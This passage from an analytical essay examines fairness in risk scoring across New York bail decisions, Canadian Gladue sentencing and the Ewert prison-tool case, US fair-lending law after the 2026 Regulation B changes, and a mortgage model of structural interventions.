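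Like inertia based on race, the adjustment is the same for everyone in a group, regardless of how the police have treated each person. It also corrects only the inputs. The outcome still includes new arrests, so a model could pass this test and still penalize people for where they live. The researchers say the adjustment's legal standing is unclear because it uses race explicitly.

### Predicting accurately and responding differently

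Another approach is to keep the score as accurate as possible and change what a high score leads to. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) question the common advice to build fairness into the predictions. In one of their examples, diabetes screening, a model that ignores race and ethnicity would lead nearly 14% of Asian patients to miss a screening they could expect to benefit from, and about 9% of white patients to get one that does them more harm than good. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues conclude that calibration is a kind of fairness.

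This advice conflicts with the repair that Arnold and colleagues propose. Both use race, but in New York calibration would probably raise Black defendants' scores, while the repair lowers them. Which is better depends largely on what happens to people with high scores. Patients with high scores get a test, so a score that is too low harms them, whereas a defendant may go to jail because of a score that is too high.

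A court can use the risk of a missed hearing to decide who gets help rather than who gets jailed. Suppose two defendants both intend to come. One has a car and a 10% chance of missing the date, while the other depends on an unreliable bus and has a 40% chance. If the court detains everyone above 30%, it jails the second defendant for lacking a car, even though a hearing missed because of bad transport is a poor measure of her conduct. If the court instead sends reminders and arranges rides for everyone above 30%, it needs the accurate figure to identify who needs that help. Lowering her score to 10% to make up for her disadvantage would mean she doesn't get a ride.

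Such help is a structural intervention, and it doesn't require the court to decide how hard anyone tried. But if the ride only reduces her risk from 40% to 35%, the judge still faces the original choice. Kolesár and colleagues estimate that releasing everyone would add at least 6.3 percentage points to the share of Black defendants who miss court or get arrested, which is currently 22.9%. Part of that increase is unavoidable, since people in jail can't miss court or get arrested.

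In 2016, after the period that Arnold and colleagues studied, New York City began encouraging judges to use supervised release instead of bail for some defendants. Kolesár and colleagues report that more people were released as a result.

The argument is weaker for arrests than for missed hearings. A reminder won't stop a violent crime, and a score inflated by heavy policing may lead to closer supervision, which gives officials more chances to catch minor violations. The penalty for those violations then matters a great deal. Arnold and colleagues cite economist Evan Rose's study of a reform that sharply reduced prison sentences for breaking the technical rules of probation. The reform nearly eliminated the racial gap in incarceration without significantly widening the gap in reoffending.

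## Canada: Indigenous background in sentencing and in prison risk scores

Before sentencing an Indigenous person, Canadian judges must consider how systemic disadvantage has affected that person's life. The duty comes from section 718.2(e) of the Criminal Code. Parliament passed this section in 1995, and it directs judges to consider all reasonable alternatives to prison for every offender, with "particular attention to the circumstances of Aboriginal offenders". As the Department of Justice Canada explains in *Spotlight on Gladue*, the bill contained no detailed guidelines, and Parliament left it to the courts to interpret the section.

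If the judge chooses prison, staff there use psychological tools to estimate the person's risk, and some of these tools count the same background against the prisoner. One prisoner challenged five of them, and the case reached the Supreme Court of Canada.

### What a judge must consider

The Court first interpreted the section in *R. v. Gladue* (1999). Jamie Gladue, a 19-year-old Cree woman, had stabbed and killed her common-law husband while drunk. She was also a victim of domestic violence, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Gladue Case*. The Court left her three-year sentence for manslaughter in place, but told judges sentencing Indigenous people in future to consider the systemic or background factors that may have helped bring the person before the court, and the procedures and sentences that would suit the person's Indigenous heritage, such as a restorative process that involves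 the victim and the community.

In *R. v. Ipeelee* (2012), the Supreme Court of Canada said that judges must accept, without asking for evidence, that colonialism, displacement and residential schools (boarding schools that separated Indigenous children from their families) still lead to less education, lower incomes and more unemployment, addiction and imprisonment among Indigenous people. Lawyers and a report must provide the facts about the particular offender.

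The two men in *Ipeelee* had long criminal records and had broken the terms of their supervision by drinking or taking drugs. Their trial judges had sentenced them to three years each, but the Court settled on one.

### Why the offender need not prove a cause

After *Gladue*, some courts considered a person's background only if the person could show that it had caused the offense. OKT Law, a Canadian law firm, lists this requirement first among the errors that the Supreme Court corrected in *Ipeelee*. The Court thought the requirement misunderstood how harm passes from one generation to the next and demanded evidence that hardly anyone could provide. Suppose a man convicted of robbery grew up in foster care, his mother drank, and his grandmother went to a residential school. Nobody can show that he would not have committed the robbery if his grandmother had stayed at home.

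Participants in Andre's experiments gave discouraged workers extra credit only when they knew what those workers would have done in better circumstances. Canadian sentencing law resolves uncertainty about this in the disadvantaged person's favor.

Some judges took longer than others to change their practice. Morton (2016) reproduces an appeal ruling about a sentencing judge who had decided that a man's Indigenous heritage "could not be linked in any meaningful way" to his offenses, "although his hip-hop affiliations could". The appeal court said that the law requires no causal link.

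Under *Ipeelee*, background changes a sentence only if it affects how much the person is to blame or shows which kind of sentence would work. The Court said that deprivation rarely, if ever, makes an act involuntary, but that it can reduce blame by limiting a person's options. This leaves judges with a blurry test that requires some connection, but not proof that the background caused the offence. They have to decide how much harder it was for this person to obey the law, and the Court gave them no way to measure this.

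### A history instead of a number

The personal facts usually come from a Gladue report. Its writer interviews the offender and, where possible, relatives and community members, and reviews available records. The report describes the person's life and the history of their family and community, then suggests sentences that are available in practice, such as a place in a treatment program. Without a Gladue report, the judge relies on the lawyers and an ordinary pre-sentence report.

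A Gladue report can show differences between two people from the same community, whereas the force formula gives everyone of the same race the same inertia. One person may have grown up with both parents and finished school, while the other lived in eight foster homes. A similar report on the two women with identical loan applications would show that one had been supporting her family since she was sixteen. It could also record effort that produced no visible improvement, such as years spent caring for a sick parent.

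The drawback of a narrative report is that it doesn't give an amount by which to reduce the sentence. One judge can take off six months and another two years after reading the same report, and it is hard to show that either is wrong. An outsider who disagrees with an inertia of 0.33 can at least recalculate everyone's score with another value. A report also depends on how much its writer found out and how much the offender was willing to tell a stranger about the worst parts of their life.

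### Objections to the sentencing rule

One objection to section 718.2(e) is that it violates the parity principle in sentencing law, under which similar offenders should get similar sentences for similar offenses. According to the summary of *Ipeelee* in Law Times' *Courts are to take judicial notice of factors impacting aboriginal offenders*, the Court replied that a difference in sentences may reflect a difference in blame. Two robbers with the same record are similar offenders under this principle only if how they came to commit robbery is irrelevant.

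LawNow, a Canadian legal magazine, calls the approach "race-based" and controversial. In *Ipeelee*, the Court denied that the section creates a discount for race and added that judges should consider systemic factors when sentencing non-Indigenous people too. This answers part of the objection, since a poor white defendant can also ask a judge to consider his childhood, but the Code does not require the judge to pay particular attention to it.

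There is also a risk that a judge who must accept the general history without evidence will start to assume that every Indigenous defendant had a terrible childhood. The Court has responded that the general history is only context and that the judge must also have information about the individual. This protection depends on someone gathering that information. When a report is thin, the judge has little besides the general history and is most tempted to rely on the stereotype.

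Finally, a shorter sentence cannot repair poverty or the effects of residential schools. The Supreme Court of Canada conceded in *Gladue* that changes in sentencing can't remove the causes of Indigenous offending. But judges decide who goes to jail, and the Court explained in *Ipeelee* how they can make matters worse. In borderline cases, judges are less likely to jail someone with a steady job and a stable home. These considerations look neutral, but they count against people whose opportunities were already limited by discrimination. Paying attention to background can stop a sentence from adding to that disadvantage. This is a good argument, and it applies just as well to risk scores that include employment and schooling.

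### Jeffrey Ewert's complaint

Jeffrey Ewert is Métis, a member of one of Canada's three recognized Indigenous peoples. He is serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder, and had spent more than 30 years in federal prisons by the time of the ruling in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada's only decision on his case. He challenged five tools:

| Tool | What it assesses |
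|---|---|
| Hare Psychopathy Checklist–Revised (PCL-R) | Psychopathy, and also the risk of reoffending |
| Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG) | Risk of violent reoffending |
| Sex Offender Risk Appraisal Guide (SORAG) | Risk of violent reoffending |
| Static-99 | Risk of sexual and violent reoffending |
| Violence Risk Scale – Sex Offender (VRS-SO) | Risk of sexual reoffending, in connection with treatment |

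Researchers had developed and tested all five tools on mostly non-Indigenous people. Ewert argued that nobody had shown they worked for Indigenous prisoners, although the correctional service used such scores in decisions about his security level, temporary absences and parole.

Ewert first complained in April 2000. The service admitted that it knew of no research validating the tools for Indigenous prisoners and promised to get an outside opinion, but never did. In June 2005 it closed his complaint and told him it was reviewing its tools. He sued at about this time, and his case went ahead in two parts. Federal courts dismissed one part in 2007 and 2008, partly because the service's review was under way. When the other part came to trial in 2015, there was no evidence that the service had finished the review.

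At the trial, the psychologist Stephen Hart testified that cultural differences probably made the tools work differently for Indigenous people, but he could not say how much. He thought the bias might be small enough to tolerate or might be profound. The government's expert, Marnie Rice, said the tools were valid and free of cultural bias, but the judge gave her evidence little weight where it differed from Hart's. A 2013 study had found that the PCL-R predicted reoffending among Indigenous offenders. Hart discounted it, partly because the sample was small.

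### The duty to check

The outcome of the case depended on a law that requires the correctional service to take "all reasonable steps" to make sure the information it uses about offenders is as accurate as possible. The government argued that this covered only record-keeping, so the service had to record a test score correctly but did not have to check whether the test worked. The government also said that a risk score can't be accurate or inaccurate, because it only predicts well or badly.

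Seven of the nine judges disagreed. The law covers "any information", and a finding that someone is likely to commit another violent crime is information about that person. Experts for both sides had treated a tool's validity as a question of accuracy. The government had also defended the tools as more objective than a psychologist's opinion, and the majority saw this as another reason to check them.

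The majority then found that the service had not taken reasonable steps. It had known about the concerns since 2000 and had studied some other tools, which it then stopped using for Indigenous prisoners. Research on these five would have been difficult but possible, and the service did none. The judges also relied on a part of the same law that requires the service to respect cultural differences and respond to the needs of Indigenous people. They quoted a statement from an earlier ruling that "identical treatment may frequently produce serious inequality", a point similar to the complaint about identical CVs.

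The Federal Court of Appeal ruled against Ewert because he had not proved that the tools gave wrong results. The Supreme Court of Canada held that he did not have to prove this, and that the question was whether the correctional service had tried hard enough to find out. This matters because only the service, which holds the records of thousands of people, can run a validation study.

### What the Court did not decide

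The Court did not find that the tools overestimate the risk of Indigenous prisoners, so Ewert lost his constitutional claims, which did require him to prove his case. He could not show that using the tools had "no rational connection" to predicting risk, or that they had led to harsher treatment of Indigenous prisoners.

The Supreme Court issued only a declaration that the service had broken the law. It did not ban the tools, cancel any decision about Ewert, or restore the trial judge's order that the service stop using the tools' results in his case. To keep using the tools, the service would at least have to study whether they work differently for Indigenous people. Depending on the study's results, it might then have to change how it uses the tools or stop using them.

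The two dissenting judges were also concerned that the service had not acted, but they agreed with the government that the duty was about keeping accurate records. They thought Ewert should instead have asked a court to review particular decisions.

Two lawyers who represented Aboriginal Legal Services in the case write in *Ewert v. Canada* (Hill and Wolfe) that the prison system is so opaque that only cases like this one offer a glimpse of how it makes such decisions.

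### What a validation study would have to show

The first thing to check is calibration. If 40% of non-Indigenous prisoners in a tool's high-risk category reoffend, but only 25% of Indigenous prisoners in that category do, the tool overestimates Indigenous prisoners' risk. If 55% of Indigenous prisoners in the category reoffend, it underestimates their risk and gives the public less protection, a possibility the Court also raised. Even a calibrated tool could be bad at identifying which Indigenous prisoners are dangerous.

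How a study measures reoffending also affects how accurate a risk tool looks. The Court noted that Indigenous prisoners are more likely to have their parole revoked, which can happen when someone breaks a condition, such as a ban on drinking, without committing a new crime. If supervisors watch Indigenous parolees more closely and a study counts every return to prison as reoffending, a biased tool could look accurate. US bail audits have the same problem because they use arrests to measure reoffending.

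### The same childhood lowers blame and raises risk

Even a perfectly accurate tool could undo what a judge did at sentencing. In an invented example, child welfare workers take Daniel, who is Cree, from his family when he is six. He moves between foster homes and schools, drops out at 15, and finds only short-term work. At 28 he commits a robbery.

| Fact | At sentencing | In prison |
|---|---|---|
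| Removal from his family | May lower his blame | Raises his VRAG score |
| Interrupted schooling | May lower his blame | Any behavior problems in elementary school raise his VRAG score |
| Unstable work | May lower his blame, or favor a sentence with job training | May raise his security rating |

The first fact makes a five-point difference to Daniel's VRAG score. The tool subtracts two points if a person lived with both biological parents until age 16 and adds three if they did not, unless the reason was a parent's death. Its risk categories are mostly seven points wide, so five points will often put Daniel in a higher one. The rating in the last row comes from the Custody Rating Scale, a separate tool for setting security levels. Ewert did not challenge this tool, which includes an item on how stable a person's life was before prison.

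Suppose the judge gives Daniel three years because of his background, and gives another man four years for the same crime. In Canada's federal prisons, people are usually eligible for full parole after a third of their sentence, and most of those who don't get it are released after two thirds.

| | Sentence | Release | Time in prison |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other man, low risk score | 4 years | Parole after one third | 16 months |
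| Daniel, high risk score | 3 years | No parole, leaves after two thirds | 24 months |

Daniel's sentence is a year shorter, but he spends eight months longer in prison. The judge would have had to cut his sentence to two years for him to spend no longer there than the other man. Actual parole decisions depend on much more than a score, but the direction of the difference matches the Court's report in *Ewert* that Indigenous prisoners serve more of their sentences before their first release.

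The judge and the prison can both be right about Daniel, because the judge is assessing his blame for a past crime and the prison is predicting whether he will commit another. If his childhood does make him more likely to reoffend, more research will not remove its effect from an accurate prediction. The duty the Court enforced in *Ewert* can help correct a tool that exaggerates his risk, but it does little for someone whose disadvantage has made him more likely to reoffend.

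Evidence that lessens a person's blame can also raise their assessed risk within a single hearing. A Canadian court can declare someone a dangerous offender and imprison them indefinitely, based largely on the risk that they will reoffend. De Agostini, in *R. v. Gladue and the over-incarceration of Indigenous Peoples in Canada*, cites the legal scholars Marie-Andrée Denis-Boileau and Marie-Eve Sylvestre, who argue that a Gladue report can therefore lead to a longer sentence. The report describes trauma and addiction to explain the crime, and the same information then serves as evidence that the person will commit another.

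In 2019 Parliament addressed this conflict for prisons by adding section 79.1 to the law on corrections. The section requires the correctional service to consider systemic and background factors in its decisions about Indigenous prisoners. When staff assess risk, they may consider those factors only if they could lower the level of risk. On its face, this would stop an official from citing Daniel's years in foster care as a reason to deny him a transfer to lower security. The rule is harder to apply to a score that already includes those years, because the official would have to know which points came from his background and subtract them. The section does not mention assessment tools.

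Changing the consequences of a high score would help prisoners without making the score less accurate. York University's *Ewert v Canada* (2018) explains that prisoners labeled low-risk have more access to rehabilitation programs, while those labeled high-risk can be segregated and have a smaller chance of parole. This is the opposite of giving rides to the defendants most likely to miss court. The Court warned that an exaggerated score could even keep Indigenous prisoners out of programs designed for them, since some of these require a low security level. If Daniel's score gave him priority for schooling and job training, his background would help him get them.

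### Indigenous people in prison since the rulings

In *Ipeelee*, 13 years after *Gladue*, the Court found that section 718.2(e) had made no discernible difference to the number of Indigenous people in the justice system, partly because judges had misunderstood it. Indigenous overrepresentation in prison has worsened since then. CBC News' *Correctional investigator calls for transfer of power back to Indigenous people* reported in 2023 that the Indigenous share of federal prisoners had grown from 25% to 32% in ten years. According to Correctional Service Canada, it was 33% in 2023–24, although Indigenous people make up 5% of the population.

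Statistics Canada's *Overrepresentation of Indigenous and Black adults in provincial and federal custody* (2026), the latest national comparison, covers federal and provincial prisons in six provinces. It found that the Indigenous incarceration rate in 2023–24 was ten times the non-Indigenous rate after adjusting for age and gender. The gap had widened in each year of the five-year study. Without that adjustment, the rate was about 11 times as high, with 89 of every 10,000 Indigenous people in custody on an average day, compared with eight of every 10,000 non-Indigenous people (Medicine Hat News, 2026). Indigenous people's younger average age therefore explains very little of the gap. Over the whole year, 7.3% of Indigenous men aged 35 to 44 spent some time in custody.

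De Agostini takes numbers like these as proof that *Gladue* and *Ipeelee* have not been enough, and that seems right. But the numbers do not show that Gladue reports have no effect on sentences. Police, prosecutors and bail courts also determine who ends up in custody, and the gap might have been wider without the reports. The Indigenous share of prisoners can also grow without any increase in the number of Indigenous prisoners. If a prison system holds 250 Indigenous people and 750 others, and the number of others falls to 530, the Indigenous share rises from 25% to 32%.

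Lawyers have more reason to request a report when their client faces a long sentence, so comparing sentences with and without one could make reports appear to lengthen sentences even if they shorten them. A province with too few report writers could run a fairer test by using a lottery to assign reports among similar cases. The test would also follow defendants through prison, since a shorter sentence may not mean less time served.

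Problems with assessment in federal prisons also go beyond the five tools. The Office of the Correctional Investigator, the federal prison ombudsman, interviewed 425 prisoners about mental health care for its 2024–25 report. Its *Backgrounder* (2025) lists findings that include discrimination and unconscious bias in the care of Indigenous prisoners, and screening that overlooks people with cognitive disabilities. The office recommended more money for healing lodges, where Indigenous communities themselves look after prisoners.

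## US lending rules: when a lender may take disadvantage into account

US lenders mostly have to ignore which group an applicant belongs to, unlike Canadian judges, who have to consider how disadvantage affected an Indigenous offender. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned discrimination by sex or marital status in any part of a credit transaction. In 1976 Congress added race, color, religion, national origin, age, income from public assistance, and the good-faith use of certain consumer rights. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the detailed rules, called Regulation B, and changed them substantially in 2026.

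### What a lender may put in a score

According to the official commentary in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), age is the only protected trait that a credit-scoring system may use as a variable, and it may not count against elderly applicants. A lender therefore can't give White applicants an inertia of 0.33 and Black applicants an inertia of 1, as Nguyen and colleagues did in their audit, or adjust its inputs by race, as Arnold and colleagues did with bail data.

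Growing up poor is not a protected trait, and lenders may generally consider any information they obtain. A lender could therefore ask all applicants about their childhood and add points for those who grew up poor, which would distinguish the two women with identical loan applications. But the commentary forbids choosing a neutral criterion in order to favor or disfavor a protected group, so the same question could be legal or illegal depending on the lender's reason for asking it.

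The same freedom also lets a lender subtract points for disadvantage. Bakker and colleagues found that where people grow up affects whether they later fall behind on debts, so a model trained on childhood data might well give the lower score to the woman who grew up poor.

### Neutral rules with unequal effects

Under the disparate impact doctrine from *Griggs*, a neutral rule can be illegal because of its effects. A lender can defend the rule by showing that it meets a legitimate business need. The defense is weaker if another model would predict about as well with a smaller disparity.

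The length of a person's credit history predicts repayment, but it also reflects family wealth. Parents with good credit can add a daughter to their credit card when she turns 18 and lend her money if she later loses her job. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for loans, and the lender makes 1,000 loans.

| Model | Group A approved | Group B approved | B's approvals divided by A's | Defaults |
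|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses length of credit history | 620 | 380 | 0.61 | 50 |
| Leaves it out | 560 | 440 | 0.79 | 62 |
| Uses rent and bill payments instead | 540 | 460 | 0.85 | 51 |

Leaving out the variable narrows the disparity but adds 12 defaults, so the lender can argue that it needs the information. The last model undermines that argument because it narrows the disparity further and adds only one default. Lenders' own staff argue over questions such as whether one extra default in 1,000 loans still counts as "about as well."

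Even the last model can't separate effort from circumstance. The woman from the comfortable household would have no missed rent payments partly because her parents paid the rent when she lost her job. Disparate-impact testing wouldn't detect this advantage, since both women are white.

### Good borrowers with thin files

Length of history also matters because a longer record contains more information. Suppose 70% of applicants are reliable and miss 1% of their monthly payments, while the other 30% miss 10%. After *n* months without a missed payment, the odds that an applicant is reliable are

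(0.7/0.3) × (0.99/0.90)*ⁿ* = 2.33 × 1.1*ⁿ*.

After six months without a missed payment, an applicant has an 81% chance of being reliable. After five years, the chance is 99.9%. A lender that wants to be 90% sure will reject everyone with less than 15 months of history, including people who would never miss a payment.

Lenders call such a short record a thin file. Adding points for everyone with a thin file would help both reliable and unreliable applicants, and about one in five of those with six clean months is unreliable. Rent or bank-account records could help lenders tell the two groups apart.

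Thin credit files may partly explain why Black 25-year-olds with spotless repayment had lower scores than white ones in the research Horwich describes, although that comparison doesn't separate missing records from other causes. The CFPB's commentary covers the general problem, including people who fail a lender's usual standards because they are new to credit or borrow from sources that may not report to credit bureaus.

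### What lenders test

Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, outside vendors and regulators for *The Fair Lending Model* about how lenders check their models. They recruited some participants through their own professional networks, so the interviews show what some lenders do but not how common each practice is.

Everyone interviewed at a lender covered by the law described a team responsible for fair lending. Lenders usually begin by sorting models by risk, and give the most thorough tests to models that approve loans or set prices. Staff then check the variables for protected traits, close proxies, and anything without an intuitive link to creditworthiness. A former regulator described green, yellow and red lists, with red variables banned and yellow ones needing more analysis.

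For the riskiest models, staff also test for disparate impact, often using the approval-rate ratio in the table above. Except on mortgage applications, lenders generally don't have applicants' self-reported race, so many estimate it from surnames and addresses. These estimates can mislead, as when an earlier audit guessed race from ZIP codes and found no bias in credit scores. One engineer said that tests of credit models mostly cover race and sex, although the law protects other groups too.

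One lender compares each group's predicted default rate with its past default rate, and considers a model low-risk if it doesn't widen the historical gap between groups. This is a reasonable check on whether the model exaggerates a group's risk. But if past discrimination made a group poorer and more likely to default, the test's baseline includes that effect.

None of these checks would reveal an effort gap among rejected applicants, like the one Fang and colleagues looked for in mortgage data.

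### What they change and what they leave alone

When a test finds a disparity, most lenders in the study remove one variable at a time and retrain the model. In the example, this would produce the second model but not the third, which needs new data. A few lenders do much more, and one engineer described building thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest of those within 1 to 2% of the best performance.

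Many participants doubted that removing single variables still works for complex models, because other variables can carry the same information. But lenders worry that using race to reduce a disparity would itself count as illegally treating applicants differently by race. Some therefore withhold race data from their modelers, who may learn only that they have to change something. Another lender gives its modelers a tool that estimates bias, but limits how often they can run it to keep them from using the results to work out applicants' race.

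Executives make the final decision, and many tolerate almost no loss of accuracy. A vendor described modelers who would reject an alternative model because it scored 0.49, compared with the original's 0.50, on a measure of how well a model separates defaulters from other borrowers. The same vendor pointed out that lenders let models get 2.5 or 5% worse over time before retraining them. A lender that accepts that loss seems to have little reason to reject a fairer model over a smaller one.

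Some lenders don't search for alternative models. A lawyer said that their bank often skips statistical tests for ordinary models based on credit data, partly because it wouldn't know what to change. Other lenders write a memo to justify the disparity. One accepted justification is that Black borrowers have lower credit scores because they default more often. That may be accurate, but it doesn't rule out a suitable alternative model.

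Participants said they did this work mainly because examiners from the regulator visit regularly, and much less because they feared lawsuits. One lawyer said that without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review". The interviews took place before the CFPB changed its rules, so lenders may already be doing less of it.

### What changed in 2026

Regulation B had recognized disparate impact since 1977 as the "effects test". In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to avoid using the doctrine as far as possible. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2025), published that November, proposed to remove it from lending rules. The agency received about 64,500 comments, most opposed, and adopted the proposal unchanged in April 2026. Regulation B now states that the Act does not provide for the effects test.

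The CFPB's main argument rests on the wording of the credit law. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under employment, age discrimination and housing laws, each time pointing to language about the effects of a decision. The credit law bans discrimination "on the basis of" certain traits and, in the agency's view, contains no such language. The agency also worries that the doctrine pushes lenders to consider race when designing policies. Opponents answer that Congress did intend to cover effects. A 1976 Senate report says that courts may look at the effects of a lender's practices and names *Griggs* as a guide.

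The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers disparate impact. The CFPB wrote in its proposal that no other court had specifically ruled on the question, but Black and colleagues write that courts have consistently found that it does. A regulation can't settle this, because courts ultimately decide what a law means.

Four organizations sued on May 27, 2026. Two are nonprofits that promote access to credit or fair housing finance, and two are companies that sell fair-lending analysis or software, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). They didn't ask the court to suspend the rule while it considers the case, so the changes took effect on July 21. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the two sides will file arguments until January 12, 2027, and expects the loser to appeal. Two more groups sued in Massachusetts in October, according to *Trump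 Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), written for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them.

For now, the effect depends on the type of loan. A mortgage lender can still face a disparate-impact claim under the Fair Housing Act. An applicant for a credit card or car loan would have to rely on state law or persuade a court that the CFPB has misread the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The CFPB acknowledged that some people may be more likely to be denied credit or pay more as a result. It expects other laws to limit this harm but could not estimate how much would remain.

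### Programs for people whom lenders would otherwise refuse

The Act also makes an exception for special purpose credit programs, which let a lender serve a group whose members would otherwise be denied credit. In 1977 regulators gave the example of a program for impoverished American Indians. The lender could turn away everyone else but could not favor men over women among the Indian applicants.

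Such a program can leave the credit score alone and change what a low score leads to, for example by accepting more risk or charging less interest. This makes it a structural intervention. The 2026 changes sharply restrict programs that for-profit lenders offer or join:

| | Before July 21, 2026 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the program may serve | People who would probably be refused or get worse terms | Only people who would be refused |
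| Race, color, national origin or sex as a condition | Allowed | Banned |
| Religion, marital status, age or public assistance as a condition | Allowed | Allowed with evidence that each borrower would be refused because of that trait |
| The written plan must | Identify the group and set out lending standards | Also give evidence of need and explain why the group would be refused |

If a program uses a protected trait, the lender must also explain in its plan why a program without that condition could not meet the need. To show the general need, the lender can use its own research, government reports, or mortgage data combined with local population data. The lender must also set an end date in the plan or state when it will review whether the program is still needed.

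The requirement for evidence about each borrower is nearly impossible to meet. Suppose a bank wants to lend to people on public assistance. It would have to show that, without the program, it would refuse each of them because of where their income comes from, a reason the Act forbids lenders to use. Critics made this objection before the rule was final. The CFPB replied that a lender seeking an exception from the Act's central ban should have to explain why it needs one, and that if something else is causing the refusals, the lender should base the program on that. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* concludes that the rule practically eliminates for-profit programs for historically underserved groups.

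*Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance* (Volkova, 2026) reported in August that seven other agencies had also rescinded 2022 guidance that encouraged the programs. *Banks ended aid to minority borrowers before official ban* (Place, 2026) described this as forbidding the programs, and reported that some banks had already ended theirs. Rescinding the guidance did not itself ban the programs, but by then Regulation B had banned for-profit lenders from using race or sex as a condition.

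Lenders can still offer programs based on income or location, even in neighborhoods where most residents belong to minorities. The CFPB confirmed that such programs need no exception if they are open to people of every race and sex and their conditions are not a pretext for discrimination.

### What is known of results

Few lenders ran special purpose programs before 2021, when the CFPB issued an opinion explaining how to set one up. It later rescinded that opinion, after changing the rules. In 2023, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders bought about 15,000 loans made through such programs, or 0.8% of their purchases. According to one comment on the proposed rule change, the total for 2022 to 2024 was 57,282 loans, with $81.9 million in subsidies. That is about $1,430 per loan, which may help with closing costs but is small next to a typical down payment.

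Wells Fargo set aside $150 million in 2022 to lower mortgage rates for Black customers. The program would not count as a special purpose credit program today, both because it used race and because offering cheaper credit to people who already qualify is no longer a special purpose.

These figures show how much lenders lent or spent, but not how many borrowers would otherwise have been refused or how many repaid. A lender with more eligible applicants than places could find out by choosing among them by lottery and tracking both those chosen and those not chosen. If the program's borrowers repaid as often as the lender's ordinary customers, its usual standards were probably too strict for them. If they defaulted more often, the program might still be worthwhile, but someone would have to cover the losses.

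### Who should qualify

Opponents of group-conscious programs argue that they treat individuals unfairly. The CFPB argues that any program limited by race or sex discriminates against everyone it excludes. A white applicant who grew up in poverty would not qualify for a program for Black borrowers, while a Black applicant from a wealthy family might. The agency also finds no evidence that people in any credit market today can't get credit because of their race or sex. It cites recent Supreme Court decisions against racial preferences, although it did not decide whether the programs are unconstitutional. Supporters reply that the constitutional guarantee of equal protection restricts governments, not private lenders.

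The case for these programs is that neutral rules preserve the effects of past exclusion. One commenter wrote that only 2% of the $120 billion in new housing that the federal government subsidized between 1934 and 1962 went to people who were not white. Families that bought homes then could pass on the gains. The same commenter put median net worth today at about $300,000 for White families and $45,000 for Black families. People whose grandparents could not get a mortgage are less likely to have the money when a lender requires a large down payment from everyone.

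The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of discrimination. The CFPB asks whether a lender would refuse someone because of race, which is direct discrimination. The down payment example involves systemic discrimination, because the lender refuses the applicant for lack of savings, and earlier discrimination partly explains why the applicant has none. Evidence that direct discrimination has declined doesn't rebut this argument. The CFPB's better answer is that a lender can base its program on savings, which would also help white applicants who have none.

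How well a race-neutral program works depends on which disadvantage it is meant to repair. Suppose 100 Black and 400 White people apply, and 39% of the Black applicants and 13% of the White applicants grew up poor, matching the national child poverty rates for 2012. A program for Black applicants would reach 39 of the 91 people who grew up poor, and 61 who did not. A program for everyone who grew up poor would reach all 91, so it is clearly better if the aim is to make up for childhood poverty. But some of the 61 may come from families that earned a decent income and still could not buy a home in a neighborhood where prices later rose. A test based on childhood poverty would miss them, but one based on family wealth could include them if the lender could verify that wealth.

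## A mortgage model in which approval thresholds alone do not close the gap

A special purpose credit program changes what happens to applicants with low scores. Zhang and Hosoi (2024), in *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality*, use a simple model of mortgage lending to work out when such a change is needed and when a lender could narrow the gap between two groups just by moving its approval threshold. In their model, the barrier lies in the consequences of a loan, not in the applicant's record.

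Each person has a probability *p* of paying on time, and the lender approves everyone whose *p* is at or above a threshold. If an approved borrower pays on time, their *p* rises by *k*, because timely payment builds credit and owning a home builds wealth. If they pay late, it falls by *ck*, so *c* is the ratio of the penalty to the reward. Rejected applicants keep the same *p*. The next round works the same way, and *p* stays between 0 and 1.

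The expected change for an approved borrower is

*kp* − *ck*(1 − *p*) = *k*[*p* − *c*(1 − *p*)],

which is zero at *p* = *c*/(1 + *c*). If *c* is 2, this break-even point is 2/3, and a loan leaves anyone below it worse off on average.

Suppose *k* is 0.1 and the lender approves two borrowers, a stronger one at 0.9 and a weaker one at 0.7. The gap between them starts at 0.20. After one round, their expected positions are:

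| Penalty for late payment | Stronger borrower | Weaker borrower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *c* = 2 for both | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| *c* = 0 for both | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| *c* = 0 for the weaker borrower only | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.20 |

The gap grows because the stronger borrower gets the reward more often and the penalty less often. When both face the same penalty, each round multiplies the expected gap by 1 + *k*(1 + *c*), as long as neither borrower reaches a limit. Lowering *c* for everyone slows this growth but can't reverse it in a single round, since the factor is still 1 + *k* with no penalty.

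The model can also represent a barrier that doesn't appear in a credit file. Suppose the two women with identical loan applications both have a *p* of 0.8, but a late payment does more damage to the woman who grew up poor, because nobody will lend her money to get through the month. If *c* is 2 for her and 0.5 for the other woman, a loan raises her *p* to 0.84 on average and the other woman's to 0.87. But Zhang and Hosoi start everyone with the same *c*, and their model doesn't distinguish someone who paid late after losing a job from someone who forgot.

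### What a threshold can do

Zhang and Hosoi prove that the advantaged group's average *p* rises by at least as much as the disadvantaged group's in a given round if three conditions hold. The lender must use one threshold for everyone, in keeping with US lending law. Nobody may reach 0 or 1 in that round. Finally, for every value of *p*, the share of the advantaged group at or below that value must be no larger than the share of the disadvantaged group.

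The paper states this result for every threshold, but it holds only for thresholds at or above the break-even point. Suppose *c* is 2, the threshold is 0.5, and two applicants are at 0.55 and 0.45. The lender approves only the stronger applicant, whose *p* falls to 0.515 on average, so the gap narrows from 0.10 to 0.065. This exception still supports the paper's broader conclusion, because the gap narrows only by harming the better-off applicant, and the other gains nothing. Philosophers call this "leveling down", and many regard it as a reason not to value equality for its own sake.

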